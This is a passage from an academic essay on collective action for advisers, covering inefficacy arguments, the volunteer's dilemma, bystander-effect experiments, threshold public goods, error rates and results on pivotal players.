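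Sometimes restraint by the whole group is useless too. *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) argues that the best reasons for thinking one person's restraint useless are often equally good reasons for thinking the group's useless. Richard's business, as Budolfson describes it, is an example. Richard prints 20,000 shirts whenever he sells 18,000 or fewer, so he would keep printing them even if every customer stopped buying. An adviser could therefore truthfully tell one customer, or all of them together, that abstaining is pointless.

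### Harms with no sharp trigger

In the cases so far, each contribution has had a small chance of a large effect. Other contributions seem certain to have an effect, but one too small for anyone to notice. Parfit thought the two cases intuitively very different. He considered it plausible, though mistaken, that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit at all, but not even plausible that a very tiny chance is no chance.

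Kagan adapted one of Parfit's examples to test this. A thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. The victim feels nothing when every switch is off and is in agony when all are on, but he can never notice a single switch being turned on or off. If no single switch changes how he feels, nobody seems to do him any harm. Kagan answered that the case is impossible as described. The victim would say he is not in pain when all the switches are off and that he is when all are on, so his answer must change somewhere in between, and at least one switch must alter how he feels. Every such case would then have triggers.

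Nefsky objected that a change in what the victim reports need not reflect a change in what he feels. She also offered a case that doesn't involve feelings. Two poor communities have an equal claim to a supply of clean water, and a fair division gives each about half. Moving a few drops from one to the other doesn't make the division less fair, but moving enough of them clearly would.

Hedden tried to answer both cases by arguing that some of the steps must make a difference, even if nobody can tell which. If each division were exactly as fair as the one before it, the last would be exactly as fair as the first, and it isn't. But he admitted that this argument doesn't cover outcomes so different in kind that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal either, as may be true of two careers. A small rise in carbon emissions, which helps some people and hurts others, might produce outcomes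 like that at every step, so that no single step makes things worse.

His solution for these cases does not need a trigger. Suppose that you control one of the thousand switches and think that any number of the other 999 people, from none to all, is equally likely to flip theirs. If you flip yours, the total number of flipped switches is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000. If you don't, it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. Every total from 1 to 999 has the same probability either way, so the only difference is that flipping your switch replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no pain with a 1 in 1,000 chance of agony. Flipping it is therefore clearly worse, whether or not any one switch makes a noticeable difference.

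Like Kagan's, this argument requires evenly spread uncertainty about what others will do. It doesn't help someone who knows that exactly 777 others have flipped their switches, and Hedden accepts that the decision theory he relies on would permit flipping if each step made things neither better nor worse. Nefsky's objection therefore remains serious for a well-informed actor. When an actor knows little about what others will do, an adviser can recommend restraint without settling whether there is a sharp trigger.

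### Before recommending anything

An adviser first has to ask whose gains the principal counts, and roughly how much. Assuming the principal is selfish is as much a guess as assuming they are selfless. Few people could state a value for w, so it is more useful to tell them where the recommendation changes. In the opening example, the adviser would recommend contributing if a stranger's gain matters to the principal at least a tenth as much as their own.

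The adviser also needs to ask what the principal knows about how close the group is to a trigger, and to add any knowledge of their own. Hedden notes that more information will usually lower the expected effect, because most actors are not at a trigger, but will raise it sharply for the few who are. For example, an adviser who has the butcher's sales figures can't honestly keep quoting the average effect of one chicken.

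A principal who wants to do good should also say what else they might do with the same money or effort. When comparing these options, it is easy to make another of Parfit's five mistakes by crediting each contributor with an equal share of the total. In an example that Kagan takes from Parfit, five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Equal shares would credit each person with five lives. But if the fifth person knew that the other four would act anyway, joining them would save nobody, and that person should have saved a single life elsewhere instead.

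The adviser's figures so far include only what the principal's choice would cause. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* argues that some principals should include more. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome, so it also counts a person's decision to vote as evidence that similar people will vote, even if the decision has no influence on them. That can justify voting in a state where one candidate is almost certain to win. Philosophers have not settled whether this theory is right, so an adviser who relies on it should disclose that and keep the resulting figures separate from the estimate of what the choice would cause.

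Finally, some principals may not want to make a sacrifice that will almost certainly achieve nothing, however large the possible benefit. Philosophers still debate whether it is rational to ignore tiny probabilities, and four of the six papers in Kosonen's thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), are about this question. Parfit replied by comparing a one in a million chance of killing one person, which it may be reasonable to disregard, with a nuclear engineer's one in a million chance of killing a million people, which few of us would want the engineer to disregard.

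The principal can make that choice only if the adviser hasn't rounded the probability down to zero, as people often do according to psychologists cited by Isaacs and colleagues. In the opening example, the adviser can accurately say that the contribution will almost certainly change nothing but has a one in a million chance of giving a million people 10 each. Saying that the contribution has no expected effect would be false, and could lead a principal who cares about those million people to decide wrongly.

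## When one contributor is enough

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models situations in which one contributor is enough, such as when a water main bursts and one neighbour has to phone the utility. Each of N actors either volunteers or stays out. If at least one volunteers, everyone receives b, and each volunteer loses c, which is less than b. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing.

In the linear commons, taking was the better choice whatever the others did. Here, phoning is better than staying out if nobody else will phone, and worse otherwise. A neighbour is decisive only when all the others stay out, so the adviser need only estimate the probability that they will. Unlike a group that needs two or more contributors, this one has no equilibrium in which nobody contributes, because anyone who expected the rest to stay out would gain b − c by phoning.

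### The mixed equilibrium

Suppose the neighbours are all alike and can't talk to each other. Any one of them would do better to stay in bed if the others were certain to phone, but to phone if the others were certain to stay in bed. So the only equilibrium in which they all behave alike is a mixed one, in which each phones with some probability between 0 and 1. The neighbours don't have to choose at random, as long as none of them can predict what another will do.

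Let q be the probability that a neighbour stays out. Phoning pays b − c for certain. Staying out pays b unless all N − 1 others stay out too, which has probability q^(N−1) if they decide independently. On average, then, staying out pays b × (1 − q^(N−1)). A neighbour will leave the choice to chance only if the two options pay the same, since otherwise they would always take the better one. Setting the two equal gives

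q^(N−1) = c/b, and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

Nobody phones if all N neighbours stay out, and the probability of that is

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The table works this out for a call that costs 1 and a repair worth 5 to each neighbour, so that c/b is 0.2.

| Neighbours | Chance that a given neighbour phones | Chance that none of the others phones | Chance that nobody phones |
|---|---|---|---|
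| 2 | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 20% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 19.7% |

A larger group is more likely to fail, even though it contains more people who could phone. In equilibrium, the chance that all the neighbours other than any given one stay in bed is c/b, however many there are. But each neighbour's own chance of staying in bed rises towards certainty as the group grows, so the chance that everyone stays in bed rises from 4% towards 20%. *Let George Do It* links the game to Olson's claim that a larger group is less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of a collective good.

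The result depends on every volunteer bearing the full cost. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) instead assumes that the cost of volunteering falls exponentially as more people volunteer. If the initial cost is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to get the good.

A neighbour's call is decisive if none of the others phones. The chance of this equals c/b at every group size, so under the decision rule a self-interested neighbour has no reason to prefer either choice. Phoning yields 4, and staying in bed yields 5 four times out of five, which also averages 4. In this equilibrium, an adviser can honestly say that the neighbour can expect the same payoff either way, but not that the call would change nothing, because even on a street of 100 households there is a one in five chance that nobody else will phone. Diekmann noted how low the payoffs are. Even with 99 other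 people who could phone, a neighbour does no better, on average, than by always phoning.

A neighbour who cares at all about the others should phone. On a street of ten, phoning costs 1 and has a one in five chance of providing 5 to each person, an expected total benefit of 10. If all ten valued each other's gains as much as their own, c/b would in effect fall from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50, and the chance that nobody phones would fall from 17% to about 1%.

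Advising a neighbour that either choice is equally good also stops being correct if the others' behaviour changes slightly. If the other nine neighbours each phone with probability 20% instead of 16%, the chance of being decisive drops to 13% and a self-interested neighbour should stay in bed. If they each phone with probability 12%, the chance rises to 32% and the neighbour should phone. An adviser to the whole street can't solve this by giving all ten neighbours the same instruction, because that produces either ten calls or none.

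### When everyone can see who should act

The game also has N equilibria that don't involve chance, each with a different neighbour as the only caller. If everyone expects the owner of the corner house to phone, that owner is certain to be decisive and should phone, and the others don't need to. Ten neighbours then gain 49 in total, compared with an average total of 40 in the mixed equilibrium. They could agree in advance on who will phone. Without an agreement, they need a visible difference that singles out one of them.

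A difference in costs or benefits can make it clear who is expected to volunteer, as Diekmann (1993) argued in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*. If three people see someone drowning and only one of them can swim, almost everyone would expect the swimmer to go in. But the mixed equilibrium implies, rather absurdly, that the non-swimmers are more likely to jump.

In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, the player with the higher cost volunteers more often, because each player's chance of volunteering has to leave the other indifferent. Suppose that either of two players can provide a good worth 100 to both, one at a cost of 10 and the other at a cost of 50. The low-cost player is indifferent only if the high-cost player stays out 10% of the time, because the chance of being decisive then equals the cost divided by the benefit. By the same reasoning, the high-cost player is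 indifferent only if the low-cost player stays out 50% of the time. The high-cost player therefore volunteers 90% of the time and the low-cost player only 50%.

Thomas Schelling's theory of focal points leads to the opposite forecast. People who can't communicate look for a solution that stands out, which here is for the low-cost player to act. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how players choose among equilibria leads to the same forecast. Diekmann tested both forecasts on students at the University of Mannheim, who each made one choice on a questionnaire. The good was worth 100 points, or about $6. The table shows the results for pairs, with roughly 30 students in each row.

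| Own cost | Partner's cost | Volunteering in the mixed equilibrium | Volunteering in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 61% |
| 40 | 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 19% |
| 20 | 80 | 20% | 84% |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 7% |

The mixed equilibrium predicts behavior badly wherever costs differ, and the larger the difference, the more clearly the low-cost player was the one who volunteered. Most of these students also made the choice that the decision rule recommends. A player with a cost of 10 had a partner who stayed out 81% of the time, far more than the 10% needed to justify volunteering. The partner, with a cost of 50, had only a 5% chance of being decisive and needed a 50% chance to justify volunteering.

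The results for groups of five were less clear. When one player had a cost of 40 and the other four had a cost of 50, only 30% of the low-cost players volunteered, compared with 56% of the others. Diekmann suspected that the 56% was a fluke, because volunteering had never been so common in three earlier experiments with equal costs. Even so, the 30% is not significantly different from the 28% who volunteered when all five had a cost of 50, so there is no sign that a small cost advantage made a player more likely to volunteer in these groups. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes a later test by Healy and Pate, in groups of two or six, in which people volunteered less often when the cost was higher.

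If one actor can provide the good at far lower cost than anyone else, and everyone knows it, an adviser can tell that actor to expect the others to wait. Volunteering is then in the actor's interest, because b − c is better than nothing, although it may seem unfair that the most capable actor bears the cost while the rest enjoy the good for free. If the actor's cost is only a fifth lower and the group is larger, the adviser has little basis for assuming that the others will expect this actor to volunteer.

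### Does a larger group fail more often?

In the mixed equilibrium, as the group grows, each person becomes less likely to volunteer, and it becomes more likely that nobody does. Experiments support the first prediction much better than the second.

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Each player earned 1 if someone volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2. The good was therefore worth 0.8 to each player, and the ratio of cost to benefit was one in four. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts, but the share of groups with no volunteer fell.

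Goeree and colleagues explained the fall with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which players usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the other, more often when the two payoffs are close. This draws everyone's behaviour towards 50%, which lowers volunteering in a pair, where the equilibrium rate is 75%, and raises it in a group of 12, where the equilibrium rate is only 12%. A modest rise across 12 people makes it much less likely that nobody volunteers. *Application*, a tutorial that refits the model to the same data, gives the volunteering rates in the third column below. The last two columns follow from those rates.

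| Group size | Volunteering in the mixed equilibrium | Volunteering in the fitted model | Nobody volunteers: equilibrium | Nobody volunteers: fitted model | Chance of being decisive: fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% | 16% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% | 12% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% | 9% |

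At these rates, a self-interested player should volunteer in a pair, is indifferent in a group of three, and should stay out of anything larger, because volunteering is worthwhile only when the chance of being decisive is above 25%. Someone who counts everyone's gains equally should still volunteer in the group of 12, because a 9% chance of giving 0.8 to each of 12 people is worth more than four times the cost.

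The fitted model treats all players as alike, but individual volunteering rates varied more than random error would produce. Goeree and colleagues therefore also tried versions in which some people get satisfaction from volunteering or particularly dislike volunteering when someone else has done so.

Earlier, Franzen (1995) tested much larger groups in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*. Each of the 203 participants made a single decision on a questionnaire, with 1 to 100 co-players. They volunteered less often in larger groups, though the decline was not steady. Overall, they volunteered more often than they would in the mixed equilibrium.

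Kopányi-Peuker tested groups of up to about 100 in a laboratory experiment in which 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each made one decision. If anyone in a group volunteered, everyone in it received €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. In groups of three, 31% volunteered at the lower cost and 20% at the higher. In groups of 15, 39 and about 100, the rate stayed between 11% and 23%, with no steady decline as groups grew. In the mixed equilibrium, fewer than 1% would volunteer in the largest groups. Raising the cost reduced volunteering significantly only in groups of three.

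Only 67% of the groups of three had a volunteer at the lower cost, and 41% did at the higher cost. Every larger group had at least one. The experiment included just one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, but if each of 100 people independently has a one-in-five chance of volunteering, the chance that nobody volunteers is negligible.

Large groups, by contrast, had too many volunteers. In the largest group with a €5 cost, about 22 of the 103 members paid when one would have been enough. The group still earned about 90% of what it would have earned with a single volunteer, and nearly 1.8 times the average in the mixed equilibrium. But an extra volunteer would almost certainly have wasted €5. If the others volunteer at a rate of 21%, the chance of being decisive is less than one in ten billion, too small to justify volunteering even for someone who counts all 103 people equally.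 Volunteering would be worthwhile for such a person only if the rate were below about 5%.

### Bystanders in an emergency

Psychologists came to the same problem after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The press reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour without helping. Later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but by then the story had prompted decades of work on the bystander effect, the finding that a person is less likely to help when others are present.

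In the best-known early experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) staged a seizure and recorded whether a participant reported it. Participants were less likely to report it when they believed more bystanders were present. But Kopányi-Peuker points out that each group had only one real participant and the rest were assistants, so the experiment could not measure how often a real group would leave a victim without help.

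Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, measured both. Eighty people in Copenhagen played as victims or bystanders. A victim started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander helped, which cost the bystander 4 points. Bystanders gained no money by helping, so b was whatever the victim's welfare was worth to them. Each bystander stated how many seconds they would wait if nobody else acted first.

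| | One bystander | Two bystanders | Four bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders who chose to help at once | 61% | 18% | 11% |
| Bystanders who chose never to help | 25% | 29% | 35% |
| Victims who got help | 75% | 93% | 98% |

Most people who held back in the larger groups were waiting for someone else to pay rather than refusing to help. Campos-Mercade took this as a sign of free riding, because someone who felt less responsible in a group would be more likely never to help than to help later. The design also excluded two other standard explanations, that bystanders fear looking foolish if they misread the situation and that they take other people's inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. Both can affect bystanders in a real emergency, where an adviser would first have to establish that anyone needs help.

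Victims did better with more bystanders because people differ. About 30% of the participants never helped. If groups were drawn at random from such a population, and everyone else would help eventually, a lone bystander would fail the victim 30% of the time, two would fail 9% of the time, and four less than 1%. The mixed equilibrium omits this advantage of larger groups because it assumes that everyone is alike. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar pattern in a different experiment, in which people gave money less often when others could also give, but the recipient ended up better off.

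People also often help in real violence, where the danger is greater than losing 4 points. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would help by about 1.1, which would raise a 90.9% chance to 91.7%.

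Earlier studies found much lower rates, some as low as 11%. Philpot and colleagues argue that those studies relied on police files or on observers in bars, who miss a lot in a chaotic fight. Their definition of helping was broad and included calming gestures and consoling the victim. The footage came from city centres full of bars, and the comparison can't prove that the extra bystanders caused the extra help. It also doesn't contradict the bystander effect, because the researchers did not test whether each person was less likely to act in a crowd.

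A witness who assumes that somebody will step in is therefore usually right, but a victim can't depend on it. The 9% chance that nobody helps may well give a witness who cares about the victim reason to act, particularly if a phone call to the police is enough. Physically separating two people may take more than one helper, in which case the first person to step in can make a second one decisive instead of redundant.

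## When several contributors are needed and roles are not agreed

Many goods need several contributors but not everyone. A strike or a fishing moratorium, for example, can succeed if a few members don't take part, but fails if too many stay out. The standard model is a game that Palfrey and Rosenthal published in 1984. Each of N actors decides, without seeing what the others do, whether to contribute c towards a good. If at least k of them contribute, the good is provided and everyone receives a benefit b, which is greater than c. If fewer do, contributors don't get c back. The actors are identical and know these numbers, but they have not agreed on who will contribute.

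If every actor makes a definite choice and k is above 1, the only equilibria are the two kinds described earlier, in which either nobody contributes or exactly k actors do. With any other number, each contributor would do better to stop, because the good is either not provided or would be provided without them.

When exactly k contribute, each contributor is certain to be decisive, which reverses the advice for the linear game. In the additive commons with a thousand actors, an actor who held back gave up 1 and got back 0.005, so a self-interested actor should take. Suppose instead that the commons survives if 500 of the thousand hold back, and that its survival is worth 5 to each actor. If exactly 499 others hold back, one more actor who does so loses 1 and gains 5, so a self-interested actor should hold back. Group size doesn't matter here, and the advice would be the same for the last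 of 500,000 contributors needed in a group of a million.

It is hard for actors to know which equilibrium the group is in. Seven actors can form 35 groups of three, and a thousand actors can form about 3 × 10²⁹⁹ groups of 500. Each of these groups is an equilibrium, and so is the outcome in which nobody contributes. An actor who can't tell which equilibrium the others expect can't tell whether to contribute.

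Unequal contributions add a further problem. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (Chen, Tao and Yu, 2021) describes a project that needs 12 units. Ten actors can each give 2 units, five can each give 5, and if the project succeeds every actor receives 35% of the total contributed. Six small contributors can sustain the project, and so can three large ones, but no mixture of the two can. A large contributor gets back its 5 units only if the total is at least 14.3, and at that level any small contributor could withdraw its 2 units without stopping the project. The paper also proves that deciding whether a successful equilibrium exists is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm can decide this quickly for every large group. The problem becomes easy if each actor's reward is large enough relative to its contribution, because any group that reaches the threshold,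 but would miss it if any member withdrew, is then an equilibrium.

### Contributing by chance

Suppose that the actors are alike, can't communicate, and each contribute with the same probability p. As in the volunteer's dilemma, an actor will leave the choice to chance only if contributing and not contributing pay the same, which requires the chance of being decisive to equal the cost ratio:

C(N−1, k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1−p)^(N−k) = c/b.

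Here C(N−1, k−1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 contributors from the N − 1 other actors. The rest of the left-hand side is the probability that those k − 1 actors contribute and the others don't.

Suppose seven firms share a river that stays clean if at least three of them treat their waste. Treatment costs a firm 1 and a clean river is worth 5 to it, so a self-interested firm should treat its waste if its chance of being decisive is above 20%.

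| Chance that each of the other six firms treats its waste | Chance of being decisive | Advice to a self-interested firm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Don't treat |
| 20% | 25% | Treat |
| 33% | 33% | Treat |
| 50% | 23% | Treat |
| 60% | 14% | Don't treat |
| 80% | 2% | Don't treat |

In the volunteer's dilemma, a neighbour's call became less valuable as the others became more likely to phone. Here the value of contributing rises at first and then falls as the others become more likely to contribute. A firm that hears that more of the others are treating their waste may have more reason to join them or less, depending on how many already do. Nöldeke and Peña show that a firm is most likely to be decisive when each of the others contributes with probability (k−1)/(N−1), which is one in three for these firms. Its chance of being decisive is then about 0.33, so if treatment cost more than a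 third of what a clean river is worth to a firm, none would choose at random whether to treat its waste.

At a cost ratio of one in five, the condition holds when p is about 17% or 54%. Both are mixed equilibria, but only the higher one is stable. If the firms start slightly above 54%, each is decisive less than 20% of the time and has a reason to contribute less. If they start slightly below 54%, each has a reason to contribute more, so behaviour tends to return to 54%. If they start slightly below 17%, contributing is unprofitable and contributions fall to zero. If they start slightly above 17%, contributions rise towards 54%.

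Even the better of these equilibria is inefficient. The river stays clean 83% of the time and the firms net 3.6 each on average, compared with 4.6 if exactly three firms treated their waste. In the 17% equilibrium, the river stays clean less than a tenth of the time and the average is 0.3.

An adviser who knows only that the other firms are self-interested and well informed can't tell whether to expect 54%, 17% or zero. Evidence of what those firms do would be more useful than any further work on costs and benefits. A report that about a third of similar firms treat their waste would settle the decision in favour of treatment, at least until many other firms received the same report.

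### What happens as the group grows

In a group of 1,000 that needs 500 contributors, if everyone contributes at random, an actor's chance of being decisive is at most about 0.025. It reaches that level only if each of the others contributes with a probability of almost exactly one half. Random contribution can therefore be an equilibrium only if the cost c is below about 2.5% of the benefit b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, c is 20% of b, so the only equilibrium in which all actors behave alike is the one in which nobody contributes.

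If the group needs half its members to contribute, a member's highest possible chance of being decisive falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size, as it did for the coin-tossing voters.

| Group size (half must contribute) | Highest chance of being decisive | Benefit needed to justify a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 40 |
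| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 1,250 |

With a cost ratio of one in five, no group of this kind with more than 16 members can sustain contribution by chance.

These are also the most favourable figures. Suppose that each of the thousand actors values the good at 100 times the cost of contributing. Contributing is then worthwhile only if the others each contribute with a probability between about 47.8% and 52.1%. Few forecasts are precise enough to place the others inside that range with confidence. An actor who counts everyone's gains equally has a wider range, but it is still limited. With a benefit of 5 each, one contribution is worth about 125 to the whole group when the chance of being decisive is at its peak. If the others contribute with a probability of 40%, that chance is below one in a billion, and the contribution is worth practically nothing.

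A larger group is less of an obstacle if the number of contributors it needs stays the same. Even then, Nöldeke and Peña proved that in the mixed equilibrium with the higher rate of contribution, each actor becomes less likely to contribute as the group grows, the group becomes less likely to get the good, and the average payoff falls. The table applies their condition to a group that needs three contributors, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5.

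| Group size (three must contribute) | Chance that each actor contributes | Chance that the group gets the good |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 97% |
| 7 | 54% | 83% |
| 20 | 17% | 70% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 65% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 0 | Approaches 64% |

Palfrey and Rosenthal observed that mixed equilibria "disappear" as the number of players grows. Each actor's probability of contributing does approach zero here, but the group's chance of success doesn't, because so many actors might each contribute.

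With a higher threshold, the equilibrium in which people contribute by chance can disappear. When Nöldeke and Peña raised the number of contributors needed to six and kept the cost ratio at one in five, this equilibrium was possible in groups of up to 22 but not in larger ones. At that cost ratio, it can survive in a group of any size only if four or fewer contributors are needed. So an adviser should worry most about the number of contributors needed. Finding three volunteers in a town of 50,000 is far easier than finding 500 in a group of a thousand.

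These results assume that nobody can tell the actors apart and that the group meets only once. If it meets again, the actors can use what happened last time to decide who contributes next, and the calculation no longer applies.

### How little noise it takes

The equilibrium with exactly k contributors can avoid all of this only if everyone does exactly what the others expect. Otherwise, no contributor can be certain of being decisive.

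Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 boat owners in a fishery intend to hold back, which is exactly the number needed. Each owner has a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what they intended, perhaps because a skipper misreads the rules or an engine breaks down. For an owner who holds back, on average about five of the other 499 who meant to hold back will fish, and about five of the 500 who meant to fish will stay in port. The owner is decisive only if the actual numbers in these two groups are equal. The chance of that is about 0.13, compared with 1 if everyone did what they intended.

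| Error rate | Contributor's chance of being decisive: 3 needed out of 7 | Contributor's chance of being decisive: 500 needed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 0.4% | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 50% (every choice is a coin toss) | 0.23 | 0.025 |

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, holding back stops being worthwhile for a self-interested owner in the large fishery once the error rate is much above 0.4%. A group of seven can tolerate a far higher rate, since each contributor is still decisive three times out of four when the error rate is 5%.

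A 1% error rate also removes almost all the difference between the two kinds of owner. Without errors, an owner who is supposed to hold back is certain to be decisive, and one who is supposed to fish is certain not to be. With errors, their chances of being decisive are about 0.13 and 0.12, so accurate advice to both is to fish, and the fishery collapses if all the owners follow it.

The fishery also becomes unreliable, because the number of boats that hold back now reaches 500 only about 56% of the time. If 10 spare owners are recruited, so that 510 intend to hold back, success is practically certain at the same error rate, but each owner's chance of being decisive falls to about 0.1%. Anyone designing such a scheme therefore faces a conflict, because spare contributors protect the good against mistakes but also give each self-interested contributor a valid reason to drop out. An owner who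 counts everyone's gains equally would still hold back, since a 0.1% chance of giving a thousand owners 5 each is worth about 5.

An adviser therefore shouldn't tell a principal that a large agreement makes the principal decisive just because its membership equals the threshold. The adviser also needs to estimate how reliably the members will comply, since a compliance rate of 99% is low for a group of this size.

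### Why a cleverer rule doesn't solve it

Replacing the threshold with another way of combining choices would not leave more people decisive. *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 1996) proves that players' influence is greatest when they all choose with the same probabilities and a simple majority decides the outcome. It also sets a limit, regardless of group size, on how many players can have more than a given amount of influence.

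Becker (2011), *On the Number of alpha-Pivotal Players*, shows why with a proof that divides up the variance of the outcome, a measure of how much it varies. If a project either succeeds or fails, this variance is at most a quarter. Each actor who can change the chance of success accounts for part of it, and the parts can't add up to more than the whole. An actor who contributes with probability e and changes the chance of success by d accounts for e × (1−e) × d². So if everyone decides by coin toss whether to contribute, at most 100 actors can each change the chance of success by 10 percentage points, whether the group has a thousand members or a billion.

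The result is compatible with the equilibrium in which exactly k actors are decisive for certain. Nobody's behaviour varies in that equilibrium, so there is no variance to divide up and the theorem sets no limit. With a 1% error rate, at most about 630 actors can each change the chance of success by 20 percentage points, under any rule. A lower error rate raises this limit, but at any fixed rate above zero, a large enough group will exceed it.

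The theorem does require actors to choose at least somewhat independently. Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues (2008), in *The Player's Effect*, proved a similar limit that requires only that each pair of players act independently of each other. They also noted that the limit disappears if all the players are certain to act alike. They measure a player's effect as the difference between the expected outcome when the player acts one way and when the player acts the other. If a thousand people always vote alike, each of them has the largest possible effect by this measure.

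But this effect includes what a vote is evidence of as well as what it causes, so it gives a self-interested person no reason to contribute unless they accept evidential decision theory. Similarly, when a thousand principals all obey the same adviser, the adviser's recommendation may decide the outcome, but each principal's choice is only evidence of that outcome and doesn't influence it.

### Bargaining and organisation

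So far the actors have not been able to talk, but letting them bargain may not be enough when there are many of them. Economists once hoped it would be, because according to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely will always reach the efficient outcome. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) examined a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them and these values are independent. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of people grows. This happens even in one of their examples where everybody knows that yes is the efficient answer.

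The obstacle is the same: each person has only a small chance of being decisive. Someone who would gain a lot from the project can claim to gain little and so pay a smaller share. This is risky in a small group, because the project may then fall short of funds, but in a large group the saving is certain and the risk is negligible.

Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, point out that this result requires the total benefit to be smaller than the cost would be if every member had the highest possible cost of contributing. If the benefit is larger, a group can pick the required number of members at random and make them contribute. Everyone would accept this beforehand, because the chance of being picked is small.

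Someone picked at random to contribute may still refuse. In an example from Battaglini and Palfrey, a community of ten needs three people to give up an afternoon for an event worth 0.5 to each member. Members value their afternoon at between 0 and 1. A member who values it at 0.8 would accept a 30% chance of having to help, an average loss of 0.24, but would not turn up if chosen. A club or a protest movement, unlike a government, couldn't compel this member to help.

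They therefore asked what a group can achieve without compulsion or payments. In their model, members have different costs of contributing, each member's cost is private and independent of the others', and some costs are close to zero. The result depends on how quickly the number of contributors needed grows with the size of the group, n. If it grows more slowly than n^(2/3), the chance of success approaches one even if the group has no organisation. If it grows faster, the chance approaches zero however well the group organises itself. At the dividing line, a group that needs 100 contributors out of a thousand members would need 10,000 out of a million, so the share who must contribute falls from 10% to 1%.

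The exponent 2/3 comes from the chance of being decisive, which is at most on the order of 1/√k. Members contribute only if their cost is below that chance times the benefit, and when the chance is small, the share of members with such low costs is roughly proportional to it. This share must be at least k/n, so k/n can't be much larger than 1/√k, and therefore k can't grow faster than n^(2/3).

However, organisation makes a great difference until the group becomes enormous. Battaglini and Palfrey analysed a simple arrangement in which an organiser asks who is willing to help, then randomly picks exactly the number needed, or nobody if too few volunteer. Each chosen volunteer knows that the others chosen will supply all but one of the contributions needed, so their own is certain to be decisive. In their numerical example, a group of 200 needs about 18 contributors and a group of 10,000 needs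 about 500. Without organisation, the chance of success is exactly zero in every group of 200 or more, whereas with organisation it is still above 20% at 10,000 members.

An adviser's recommendation can therefore depend on whether someone can count the volunteers before anyone contributes. For societies of tens of millions, Battaglini and Palfrey conclude, much as Hardin did, that voluntary organisation isn't enough and that a government with enforcement powers is necessary.

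Their result is more encouraging for unorganised groups than the calculations with identical actors, mainly because it assumes that some people lose almost nothing by contributing. That assumption is plausible for signing a petition, but much less so for a commons in which every user would lose a large part of their income by holding back. For such a commons, the figures for identical actors are the better guide.

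### Large groups in the laboratory

*An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest laboratory study of group size, with 5,220 participants in groups of up to 100. The researchers concluded that small groups behave much like large ones, which seems at first to contradict all this.

Weimann and colleagues connected laboratories at four German universities over the internet so that groups of 60 and 100 could play a single game. A silent video link let the players see that the others were real. In the sessions published in 2019, each player received €1.20 in each of ten rounds and could put any part of it into a common fund. After every round, players learned the average contribution. Groups of eight, in which each euro contributed returned 25 cents to every member, began by contributing about 40% of what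 they had and ended at 13% to 15%. The groups of 60 and 100, whose contributions appear in the first section, began by contributing almost as much and declined in the same way, but finished lower.

Contributions in the large groups depended heavily on whether each euro contributed returned 2 or 4 cents to every member. The researchers attribute this to how obvious it is that everyone gains if everyone contributes. If all members of a group of 60 contribute a euro, each gets back €1.20 when the return is 2 cents, so the gain is easy to miss. When the return is 4 cents, each gets back €2.40. The researchers measure how obvious the gain is by subtracting 1/N, the return at which cooperation in a group of N people just breaks even, from the actual return to each member.

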